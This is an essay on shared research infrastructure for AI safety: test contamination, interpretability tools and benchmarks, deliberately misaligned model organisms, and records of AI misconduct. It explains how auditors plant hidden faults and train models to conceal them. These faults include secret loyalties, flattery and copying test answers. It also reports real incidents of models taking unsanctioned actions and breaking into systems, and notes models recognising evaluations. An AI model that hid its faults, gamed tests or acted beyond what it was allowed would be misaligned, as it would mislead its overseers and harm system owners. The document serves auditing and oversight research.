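Public test items also end up in training data, where an AI model can memorise them. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote roughly 1,000 new problems to match a popular public set. Some AI models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, although the leading models of the time showed little difference. The problem may be worse for alignment tests, because an AI model trained on published scenarios could learn what such tests look like in general and then recognise new ones.

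Keeping test items private prevents models from memorising them as long as they stay secret, but it also prevents outsiders from finding wrong answers, and outsiders found many of the errors in public tests. Abbas and colleagues add that shared collections have no standard way to use private tests, because every owner restricts access differently. Running a private test on a hosted AI model also sends the questions to the company that owns the model. A contract can forbid the company to keep them, but the test's owner has to trust the company to comply.

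Renewing a suite avoids some of this. LiveCodeBench, which is in AISI's catalogue, keeps collecting new problems from programming contests, so researchers can test an AI model on problems that appeared after its training. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind replaced each of 23 hard BIG-bench tasks with a harder one, because AI models had largely mastered the originals. But scores from different editions aren't comparable. Maintainers can run several AI models on both editions to measure the difference, but this adds to the cost of each new edition and requires that the old AI models still be available.

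Keeping test items private does little to stop an AI model from recognizing a test, since the model can notice an unnatural situation without having seen it before. Renewing the items helps somewhat more if each edition is also more realistic. Petri's seeds suit renewal well because an auditor can turn one seed into many different conversations, but the 170 built-in seeds are public and will also need replacing.

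The most sensible arrangement is probably for maintainers to publish the code, the scoring rules and a few sample items, and leave the remaining items with an organisation that doesn't sell AI models. They would publish the whole edition when it is retired, so that outsiders could look for errors and correct old scores. FlyWire's numbered snapshots already let people recheck old results this way. But a set of test items may last only until the next few AI models come out, whereas White's wiring data were still in use after 32 years. Funders would therefore have to pay for writing new items as well as for maintaining the software.

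## Shared tools for interpretability research

An AI model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its answer, so researchers also want to see what the model computes while producing that answer. They use a small set of shared programs that let them pause the model partway through a calculation, read the numbers and change them.

### One experiment, step by step

A language model splits a text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called activations. Each list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, an old 12-layer model that researchers still use because it takes little compute to run. The model uses the last token's final list to calculate a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

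A standard example, used by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary". Suppose a researcher wants to know at which layer GPT-2 has worked out who should get the apple:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record the logits for "Mary" and "John".
2. Run it on a second version in which Mary gives the apple, so that the right ending is "John". Save the last token's activations after layer 6.
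3. Run the first sentence again, but replace the last token's activations after layer 6 with the saved ones.
4. Compare the logits.

Let d be the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". If d is 3 for the first sentence, −3 for the second and 1 after the replacement, the replacement has moved the answer

(3 − 1) / (3 − (−3)) = 1/3

of the way. The researcher then repeats this for every layer. After the last layer the share is always 1, because only the last token's activations determine the answer. If the share jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 between two layers, most of the information about who gets the apple reaches the last token there.

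This method is called activation patching. NNsight, one of the tools for it, can run a cruder version in a few lines of Python. The code sets the first layer's output to zero, saves activations from a later layer and reads off the predicted next word.

### Who does what

Researchers can run this kind of experiment with either TransformerLens or NNsight. TransformerLens uses the same names for corresponding parts of many AI models. NNsight works on any model written in PyTorch, the most common programming library for neural networks. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs NNsight experiments on large models that it hosts.

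The other main tools help interpret activations. SAELens trains and loads sparse autoencoders, which translate activations into something closer to concepts. The circuit-tracer library draws a graph of the steps that led to an output. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs reveal these steps only partially, and that participants in the company's fellowship programme led the work with help from the nonprofit Decode Research. Neuronpedia is a public website where people can browse the results and try many of the methods without writing code or owning a graphics processor.

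| Tool | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Rewritten; version 3.0 came out in April |
| NNsight | Version 0.8.4 came out in November |
| NDIF | Open to researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator |
| SAELens | On version 6, under active development |
| circuit-tracer | Works with many more AI models since version 0.3.1 |
| Neuronpedia | Runs on a new engine, released in August |

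### Sparse autoencoders

Activations are hard to read directly because each number usually helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form. An encoder turns the activations x into the long list h, and a decoder uses h to produce x̂, an approximation of x:

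h = ReLU(W_E · x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D · h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ hᵢ

The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second penalises large or numerous non-zero entries in h. The constant λ sets the balance between them. A typical autoencoder might have 65,000 entries, of which 20 to 200 are active for any one token. Ideally, each entry responds to one recognisable concept. Google DeepMind gives an example of one that responds to online scams and fraudulent emails.

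The penalty can also distort the concepts. Every pig is a mammal, so a text about pigs should activate both a "pig" entry and a "mammal" entry. The penalty is smaller when only one is active, so training may produce a "pig" entry and a "mammal except pig" entry. Someone who looked only at the second might wrongly conclude that the AI model doesn't represent pigs as mammals.

Training good autoencoders is expensive, so laboratories share them. Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), covers every layer of all Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which predict a model component's output from its input and are better suited to circuit tracing. Neuronpedia lists further sets from Alibaba for its Qwen models, from Fudan University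 for Llama 3.1 8B and from Goodfire for Llama 3.3 70B.

An autoencoder fits only the AI model and layer that supplied its training data, so each new generation of Gemma needs new autoencoders. Neuronpedia already hosts Gemma 4 models, and the autoencoders it lists for them come from David Chanin rather than Google. Chanin helps maintain SAELens.

### The storage problem

Suppose an AI model has 4,096 activations per token after each of its 32 layers, and each activation takes two bytes. One million tokens, roughly the length of eight novels, then require

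1,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 8.2 gigabytes per layer

8.2 gigabytes × 32 layers ≈ 262 gigabytes

A laptop could hold the first amount but often not the second. Training an autoencoder takes far more text. Storing activations for 300 million tokens takes about 2.5 terabytes for one layer and about 79 terabytes for all 32. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes while making Gemma Scope 2, about 420,000 times the 262 gigabytes in the example. Some programs recompute activations as needed instead of storing them, which saves space but makes it slower to try different settings.

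The AI model itself also takes up memory. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model that NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* shows as available, needs 810 gigabytes for its parameters at two bytes each. Just storing the parameters would take at least six of the highest-memory graphics processors NDIF uses.

NDIF's solution is to run experiments where the model is hosted. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that records a researcher's instructions on their own computer and later runs them on a shared machine. The researcher adds `remote=True` to the code, and the system returns only the values they marked for saving. The last token's 4,096 activations at one layer of the model, for example, take up about 8 kilobytes per prompt.

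Ordinary supercomputers handle short interpretability experiments badly because they give each user a block of machines for a long job, and users must each load their own copy of the AI model. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, many researchers share one loaded copy on NDIF's hardware, and a task can take a fraction of a second. Researchers outside the United States can run NNsight on their own machines, but they need an American collaborator to use NDIF's hardware.

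Organisations with their own large clusters can instead use UK AISI's *vLLM-Lens*, which adds activation reading to vLLM, a fast program for running AI models. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, it was about eight times faster than the standard Hugging Face software and 45 times faster than TransformerLens. The developers ran this test on the cluster they had optimised the tool for, and they expected a new version of NNsight to match its speed on single processors. vLLM-Lens also took under five minutes to run three lie detectors on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. It reads activations only between layers. But it works with Inspect, so researchers can add an activation-based lie detector to an ordinary evaluation.

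### How new architectures broke TransformerLens

Until 2026, TransformerLens had its own implementation of a language model, and its developers had to fit every new architecture into it. This let researchers write an experiment once and run it on any supported model. But adding each architecture took a lot of work, and any small difference from the original could introduce a bug. Requests for new models came in faster than the developers could add them.

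*TransformerLens 3.0* (Jonah Larson, 2026) describes a rewrite of the library that keeps Hugging Face's implementation of each AI model and adds an adapter that translates the model's structure into TransformerLens's standard parts. The new version supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models at launch, while version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families at its release. Larson is also building a tool that uses Claude to draft new adapters.

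The old loading system still works in version 3, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove it. Some users lost features when version 3 launched, including the old setting for splitting a model across several graphics processors.

This design makes TransformerLens even more dependent on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which NNsight's usual workflow and newer versions of circuit-tracer also depend on. Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* describes a small team maintaining software used by tens of thousands of projects. If that team reorganised the library, many interpretability tools could break at once. Apple caused similar problems for OpenWorm's body simulation when it dropped OpenCL.

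Neuronpedia began with a game in which players explained what individual neurons do. They submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's, but Neuronpedia closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question. In January 2026 Neuronpedia was using NNsight to run several AI models. By August it had built its own program, interp-engine, which now runs its main services. Johnny Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that the program runs one large model more than 40 times as fast as Hugging Face's library.

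Four programs now do overlapping jobs, so developers can compare their outputs. When Lin's team checked interp-engine against other programs on more than 50 AI models, it found several wrong outputs in the other programs and helped fix them.

### Shared names and NeuroML

An experiment has to specify where in the AI model to read or replace activations. According to nnterp, an add-on to NNsight, the stack of layers is named `transformer.h` in GPT-2's code and `model.layers` in LLaMA's. A researcher who switches from one model to the other therefore has to change the experiment's code as well as the model's name. nnterp gives the parts of every model names close to LLaMA's. TransformerLens uses a different naming scheme, and interp-engine uses a third, with 34 standard positions.

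OpenWorm's NeuroML files contain enough information for a simulator to run a whole network, whereas the naming schemes for AI models only identify the parts of an existing program. Those schemes are enough for most purposes because anyone can download the program. Having the original program also makes adapters easy to verify. TransformerLens runs the adapted model and the original on the same input and checks that the outputs match. OpenWorm cannot check its simulation this way because the original is a living worm.

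Dumas (2025) points out in *nnterp* that rebuilding every model gave users consistent names but introduced numerical errors, while using the original models gave exact results but inconsistent names. nnterp and TransformerLens 3.0 both try to provide exact results and consistent names by adding the names to the original models.

TransformerLens also renamed its own parts in 2026. For example, `hook_resid_pre` became `hook_in`. It kept the old names as aliases to avoid the kind of breakage that OpenWorm fears from renamed variables, but Larson may drop the aliases in version 4.

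Version 2 rearranged an AI model's parameters when loading it, which made some analyses easier without changing the model's predictions. Version 3 does this only if the user asks for it. The same experiment can therefore record different activations in the two versions without producing an error message, so a published result should include both the version and this setting.

### Who maintains and pays for the tools

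Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda created TransformerLens but handed it over long before 2025, when its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, asked for money to write the new version. More than 500 public code repositories depended on the library, including some from METR and Apollo Research. Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* lists a request for $10,000 for two months of Meyer's work and $3,000 for a colleague he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have kept Meyer on the project for the rest of the year. Nanda paid for the first two months, and Meyer later secured full-time funding until the end of 2025.

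Meyer then had to step back. Larson, who knew him from a previous job and had been contributing since autumn 2025, became the main maintainer in February 2026 and released the new version two months later. This was a good result, but it depended on Meyer happening to know a suitable engineer.

NDIF has much steadier support. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* reports a $9 million award from the US National Science Foundation to Northeastern University. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* lists April 2028 as the award's end date and shows that the foundation had committed $6.2 million by August 2025. The award's four-year term is long for AI, though short compared with the decades of public funding for the worm stock centre.

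Neuronpedia and SAELens both belong to Decode Research. Neuronpedia's supporters include Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and the Long Term Future Fund. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) credits people from Decode Research and NDIF with extending Anthropic's circuit-tracing library to other models. A small group therefore maintains several of the main tools. Its members cooperate easily, but losing two or three of them would affect most of the field.

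### Testing whether a method finds the right parts

A circuit is the set of parts and connections that an AI model uses for a task. Many methods are meant to find circuits, and until recently each paper tested its own method in its own way. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares them on the same four open-weight models and the same four tasks: the Mary-and-John sentences, simple arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

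To test a circuit, MIB keeps its connections intact and gives everything else the activations from a second, altered input. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the answer should hardly change. The score is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference like d in the experiment above. N is the whole model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with nothing intact. If these give 3, 2.4 and −3, then f = 5.4/6 = 0.9.

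A large circuit easily scores well, so MIB calculates f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plots f against size. The area between this curve and the line f = 1 measures how far the circuits are from the full model's behaviour, so 0 is the best score. On the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2, randomly chosen circuits score 0.75, and the best methods score 0.02 to 0.03.

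The best methods overall use calculus to estimate the effect of each connection instead of replacing connections one at a time. Replacing them is more exact but did worse on one of the models, perhaps partly because it is so slow that the researchers used fewer examples. It can also miss backups, because if either of two connections can do the job, removing one at a time makes both look unimportant. Eve Marder made much the same point about electrical synapses in the fly.

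MIB's second part tests whether a method can find a particular concept inside an AI model, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25 = 42. Nothing is carried in 30 + 47. If researchers copy only the "carry" from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The next table gives the share of trials in which Llama 3.1 8B answered as predicted, averaged over its layers.

| Where researchers looked for the idea | Position of the right answer | Carried 1 |
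|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to match the idea | 74% | 54% |
| Individual neurons | 69% | 47% |
| Entries of a sparse autoencoder | 55% | 38% |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder entries are no better than plain neurons for this purpose. The comparison is slightly unfair to the autoencoders, which came from a general-purpose set that nobody had trained for these tasks. But people share such sets mainly because they should be useful for many tasks. No method reliably found the carried 1.

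MIB also has a private test set. Participants upload their circuits and the organisers test them on open-weight models, so the organisers don't have to send the questions to anyone else, as they would with a hosted model.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB. Three teams entered the circuit part and one entered the other part. Combining several existing methods raised one circuit score (higher is better) from 2.30 to 2.43 on GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 on a small Qwen model. These gains are useful, but four entries are few for a benchmark meant to serve a whole field, though the leaderboard remains open.

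### An audit of SAEBench

Researchers usually judged an autoencoder by how well it reproduced activations with a given number of active entries. SAEBench added tests of how well autoencoders serve their intended uses, for a total of eight measures. Karvonen and colleagues applied these to more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. One test changes the entries for Paris so that the AI model gives Japan as the city's country, then checks whether the model still gives French as its language.

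Matryoshka sparse autoencoders were slightly worse at reproducing activations but much better at separating concepts. Anyone who used only the older measure, reproduction accuracy, would have rejected them. Google DeepMind used the Matryoshka technique for Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, then tested six of SAEBench's tests. He ran each one five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two autoencoders tested once each must differ by about

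3.93 · s

before the difference is reliable. For the best test, which checks how well a few entries can detect known concepts in 113 datasets, this comes to 0.008 on an average score of 0.80. For one setting of a test called Targeted Probe Perturbation, it is 0.083 on an average score of only 0.094, so a single run is almost worthless.

That test and another, Spurious Correlation Removal, had a worse fault. At some settings, autoencoders scored lower the longer they trained. Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts so that he could calculate how many each autoencoder had found. At some settings, Spurious Correlation Removal gave better autoencoders lower scores. He advises against using either test.

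Even the sound tests are unreliable at detecting small differences. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka designs three times each, and only seven of 34 measures could distinguish the designs with confidence. On several others, a different design scored best in each of the three rounds of training. Many papers propose improvements of about this size, so some of the reported progress is probably luck.

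Chanin is also an author of SAEBench, which already includes the 113-dataset test. The artificial activations come from a newer benchmark, SynthSAEBench. Researchers can also create a right answer by planting a known fault in an AI model. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still finds no widely accepted benchmarks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims can be proved wrong, reproduced and used for prediction, and none passes on all three.

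### Full access, but not to the best models

*NDIF*, an abstract written for neuroscientists, notes that nobody can record or control a whole brain's activity in fine detail. In an open-weight model, a researcher can replace any activation and repeat the experiment a thousand times on an undamaged copy. With the same software and settings, the results will be identical apart from small rounding differences. Most of the noise in Chanin's audit came from the tests, which choose their samples at random, rather than from the model.

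This is an enormous advantage, and MIB would be impossible without it. It lets researchers discover quickly and cheaply that a method doesn't work.

The main disadvantage is that companies keep the most capable AI models closed. NDIF points out that people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can send inputs and receive outputs but can't see or change anything in between. Companies have given the public research tools and weaker models. Google, Meta and OpenAI have released open-weight models, and Google has also released autoencoders for its own. Anthropic has published several methods through Neuronpedia, but the public versions run on other companies' models, and Neuronpedia lists none of Anthropic's models.

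How much this matters depends on whether findings carry over from one AI model to another. UK AISI's introduction to vLLM-Lens cites a 2026 study that found evaluation awareness in the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models. Outsiders can therefore study at least one worrying behaviour in the largest open-weight models, but would have missed it if they had studied only models that fit on a single graphics processor. Closed models may also have behaviours that no open model has. I think the advantage of full access outweighs this drawback for developing and comparing methods, but a method that outsiders cannot run on a particular closed model is of little direct use for deciding whether that model is safe.

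Bau Lab, the Northeastern University group behind NDIF, proposes a compromise in which researchers run experiments inside a hosted AI model without possessing it. A company could offer this for a closed model and limit how much data each user saves, since large numbers of activations might help someone copy the model. The company could also see every experiment its critics ran. A neutral host would solve that problem, but the company would then have to trust the host with the parameters.

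## Shared datasets and deliberately misaligned models

A researcher with complete access to an AI model's activations may still not know whether a method for finding hidden faults works. Worm biologists can test their methods on strains with known defects. For example, a method must be wrong if it indicates plenty of neuropeptide signalling in the unc-31 mutant, which has none. Laboratories can order such mutants from the publicly funded stock centre, so two groups that disagree can at least study the same strain.

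One reason to train faults into a model deliberately, according to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), is that the truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown. Researchers who download a deliberately misaligned model get an exact copy and can check their findings against its known faults.

### How to plant a fault

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 faults in Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. One is a secret loyalty that makes the model slightly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others include flattering users, inventing citations and writing programs that pass a test by copying the expected answers.

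Each fault was planted in Llama in two ways. In the first, a version of Claude played PRISM-4, a fictitious AI model with the fault, and produced 3,000 conversations that showed the fault. Llama was trained on these and 3,000 ordinary conversations. In the second, Llama was trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the fault. When told that it was PRISM-4, Llama behaved as the documents described.

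Both methods leave the original parameters alone and learn a small correction to them, called a LoRA adapter. For a table of parameters W, the corrected table is

W′ = W + B · A

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Some of Llama's tables are 8,192 by 8,192, or 67 million numbers. At AuditBench's setting, where the short side is 64, A and B together hold 64 × (8,192 + 8,192), or about one million. A laboratory can therefore share a fault as a fairly small file.

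At this stage the models often confessed to the fault when asked, which made them too easy to audit. A second round of training taught them to hide it. The milder version trained them on replies with the confession edited out, and the stronger version also penalised the original confessions. With two ways of planting each fault and two ways of hiding it, there are four models per fault, or 56 in all.

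The researchers then checked that each model still had its fault. They tested each model on 50 scenarios and had another AI model rate from 0 to 10 how clearly each answer showed the fault. All 56 models showed their fault more often than untrained Llama.

A high rate of the intended behavior doesn't show that a model has learned to respond to the trigger. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, gave medical models demographic biases, including one that diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women. If such a model gave that diagnosis in 80% of cases about women and in 75% of the same cases with the patient's sex changed, it would mostly have learned to give the diagnosis regardless of sex. The check therefore needs two rates, one with the trigger and one without, and the first should be much higher.

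The last step is to document how the models were trained and tested. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) records the adapter's settings, the number of answers sampled and the AI model that judged them. Training one of its misaligned models took 20 to 75 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor, so complete instructions for making a small model are almost as useful as the model itself.

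### Scoring an auditor

The auditor in AuditBench is itself an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden fault. A second AI model marks the audit as a success if any guess is right. With 16 audits of each of the 56 models, every tool gets

success rate = successful audits / 896

Sheshadri and colleagues first let the auditor use ordinary chat alone, then added one tool at a time.

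| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, from many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message, from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Auditor forces the first words of a reply, with many varied openings | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri's standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

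The top three techniques rely on a helper model that writes varied prompts. Without it, they did no better than plain chat, partly because the auditor often didn't use them.

Interpretability tools did less well. They raised success from 40% to 47% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and received the milder concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, they made the auditor slightly worse. The auditor also had more trouble understanding evidence than finding it. For example, a sparse autoencoder picked out entries about programming-contest problems in the model that copies out test answers, but the auditor still asked generic questions.

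The best result for sparse autoencoders came from a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor found this scepticism in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder. But the model was one of 12 that the researchers used while developing their tools, so the result is not an independent test.

The scoring has two weaknesses that later collections could fix. Every model has a planted fault and wrong guesses aren't penalized, so the success rate doesn't show how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model. The list of faults is also public. An auditor who had read it and named ten of the 14 at random would succeed 71% of the time, a higher rate than any tool in the table achieved. Haiku 4.5 came out before AuditBench and can't have been trained on the list, but newer AI models may have been. A repeat of the experiment needs some unpublished faults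 and some unmodified copies of Llama.

People can also act as auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. But human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer.

### The public collections

Before AuditBench, researchers had only a handful of deliberately misaligned models to test auditors on. Several other collections now exist, mostly built on much smaller base models.

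| Collection | Base models | Planted behaviour | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 hidden faults | 56, plus Qwen 3 14B versions |
| Emergent misalignment | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Bad medical, financial or sports advice | 6 |
| Pando | Gemma 2 2B | Hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions | 80 in Wang and colleagues' sample |
| Model Organism Lottery | OLMo 2 1B | Three harmless quirks | 19 in Wang and colleagues' analysis |

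AuditBench's release includes the training data, the auditor and the code that produced the models. Wang and colleagues released the data and models for their three medical biases.

A modified model inherits its base model's licence. Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta and Google have written their own terms for Llama and Gemma, and anyone who shares a modified version has to pass those terms on.

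Emergent misalignment differs from the other cases because an AI model that researchers train on bad advice in one field starts misbehaving in others too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three such models with 168 prompts from outside their training subject and sampled eight answers to each prompt. The models trained on bad medical advice and bad sports advice each gave misaligned answers 27% of the time, and the model trained on bad financial advice did so 35% of the time.

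### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

An auditor that finds planted faults may only be good at noticing the planting. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 specially trained models with their originals. They ran both on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

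δ = mean(h_trained − h_original)

They then translated δ into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "Culinary", although the input text had nothing to do with food. An AI auditor that could see such traces did more than twice as well as a chat-only auditor at identifying the general aim of the training, and over 30 times better on the details. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly reports that the behavioural changes are concentrated in one dominant direction of the changed parameters.

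AuditBench has a similar problem. Prompting the target to continue raw text worked in more than 80% of audits on models trained on documents, but much less well on models trained on conversations. The tool probably succeeds on the first group because those models were trained to continue documents.

Planting a quirk can also damage a model. Wang and colleagues compared two models from the Model Organism Lottery that both showed their quirk about 71% of the time, and found that one chatted normally while the other repeated itself. The logit lens is a tool that reads a middle layer's activations as if they came from the final layer. Across the 19 models, it found the quirk more easily in the less damaged ones. So planting makes some tools look better than they are and others look worse.

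Wang and colleagues checked 11 earlier projects. All reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but only four fully reported tests of general knowledge, and none fully measured the quality of ordinary chat. This assessment is slightly unfair to AuditBench, whose appendix tests whether the models still follow instructions.

Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data indiscriminately, because in their tests it could make the models chat worse. They prefer to blend the faulty model with its original:

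W_new = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_faulty

The fault has its full strength at q = 1 and is gone at q = 0. The maker looks for a value in between that keeps the fault but undoes most of the damage.

Some misaligned models, however, have faults that are much less artificial than an invented loyalty, though they still start from a narrow dataset. In emergent misalignment, nobody writes the broad misbehaviour into the training data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* describes a model trained only on conversations in which a user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it, then tested on whether it also confirms wrong answers. A company could easily leave out examples of users being wrong in ordinary training.

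Planted faults are useful for comparing tools, provided the collection includes several training methods, but they are weaker evidence that a particular product is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" to argue that severe hidden misalignment is somewhat unlikely in its models. The strength of that argument depends on how closely those processes resemble ordinary training.

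### Transcripts and incident records

Researchers can check planted faults against records of real misbehaviour, but few such records are public in a usable form. The best documented case is the UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in which Mythos 5 targeted a real software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and covers one of the nine transcripts in depth and the other eight more briefly. UK AISI published its own investigation at the same time, so readers can compare the two accounts.

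Most records stay inside companies. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, which the search had missed. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

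FlyWire's swapped images were discovered because outsiders were using the data, whereas here preparing to share the data was enough to reveal the error. But Anthropic published the correction as a new article, and the public has no dataset with an edit history showing what changed or who noticed the error.

The AI Incident Database, a public website, covers many more cases, but it relies mainly on news reports, which rarely include a transcript. AuditBench's training conversations are public and have known labels, but all of them are synthetic.

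Evaluation logs are also scarce. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) looked for the individual answers behind published scores on its tasks, and none of the 16 eligible sources had released them. The paper does release its own answers, in 88 files. A permanent identifier leads to version 1.2.0 of the release, the one the paper describes, even if a newer version exists. Some of the papers it audited did not allow others to republish their text, so the release contains links, a script to fetch the text, and a hash of each file (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file).

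Versioning fails if corrections don't reach the public copy. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) describes a project whose maintainers had corrected the names of AI models in their manuscript, but the public archive still had the old names in its instructions, results tables and code. People had been updating several copies by hand, and each copy looked consistent on its own.

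### What stays private and who gets to see it

Some secrecy is justified. A transcript of a successful cyberattack may help the next attacker, published test items leak into training data, and users' conversations contain personal details. The medical collection avoids the privacy problem by using exam questions instead of patient records.

The danger of releasing a misaligned model depends on what it gives people that they don't already have. Withholding a small model that gives bad financial advice achieves little when anyone can train one in an hour. Anthropic trained three models that delete data and break code when the company's own staff use them, and included them in a blind test of its auditing. These are versions of an internal model, so releasing them would also release the company's parameters.

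Companies have started to give outside reviewers more information than they give the public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see which information the public version left out.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of the August 2026 report for METR and assessed it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low, mainly because its models' abilities were still limited. But examples left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

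Anthropic did not use its power to veto the review or redact any part of it, so the public could read the reviewers' conclusion. Readers still couldn't judge the examples behind it.

Two weeks later METR published a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had much wider access. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is different from preventing misuse, though it can also be defended on safety grounds. The agreement let METR disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

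This is better than saying nothing, but the public has to trust METR's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Her objection is strongest for evidence like the monitoring examples, which outsiders might reasonably interpret differently from the reviewers.

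### A specification for a shared release

A release that borrows from the biologists and respects these limits could consist of the following parts:

1. **The models.** The exact base model, the faulty versions and an untouched copy as a control, with the licence for each.
2. **The fault.** A description, its trigger, and how often it appears with and without the trigger.
3. **The recipe.** Training data, settings, random seed and the name of any AI model used as a judge.
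4. **A damage report.** Knowledge, chat quality, written reasoning and activations, each compared with the base model.
5. **The records.** Every test answer and transcript, with its label and the person or program that assigned it.
6. **The change log.** Every correction, with its date, reason and author.
7. **The withheld list.** An entry for each item left out.

A named maintainer would look after the release, and the one-month limit suggested for evaluation suites would apply here too. Published versions would never change. Each correction would go into a single master copy, from which a program would generate the archive, instructions and results tables, so that no file kept an old name.

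Suppose 60 transcripts in version 1.0 of a dataset are labeled "deceptive", and a lie detector catches 45 of them, or 75%. An outsider then shows that four of the 15 it missed are harmless role-play. Version 1.1 corrects those labels, so the detector's score rises to 45 of 56, or 80%, even though the detector hasn't changed. If a paper states which version it used, its figure stays correct and readers can see why the two figures differ.

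The outsider's name would appear beside the four corrections. Anyone who made more than 10% of the accepted corrections to a version, the threshold FlyWire uses, would become a named contributor to that version. Maintainers should also be able to add people for a single important discovery.

Access would have three levels.

| Level | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Mild faults, recipes, code, sample transcripts, the change log and the withheld list |
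| Registered | Identified researchers who accept conditions | Models that could help an attacker, and transcripts without personal details |
| Custodian | Staff of an organisation that doesn't sell AI models | Unpublished faults and raw transcripts |

Researchers would send their auditing methods to the custodian for scoring, much as MIB's organisers already test circuits on private data. The custodian would publish faults once new ones had replaced them, as test makers do with retired questions.

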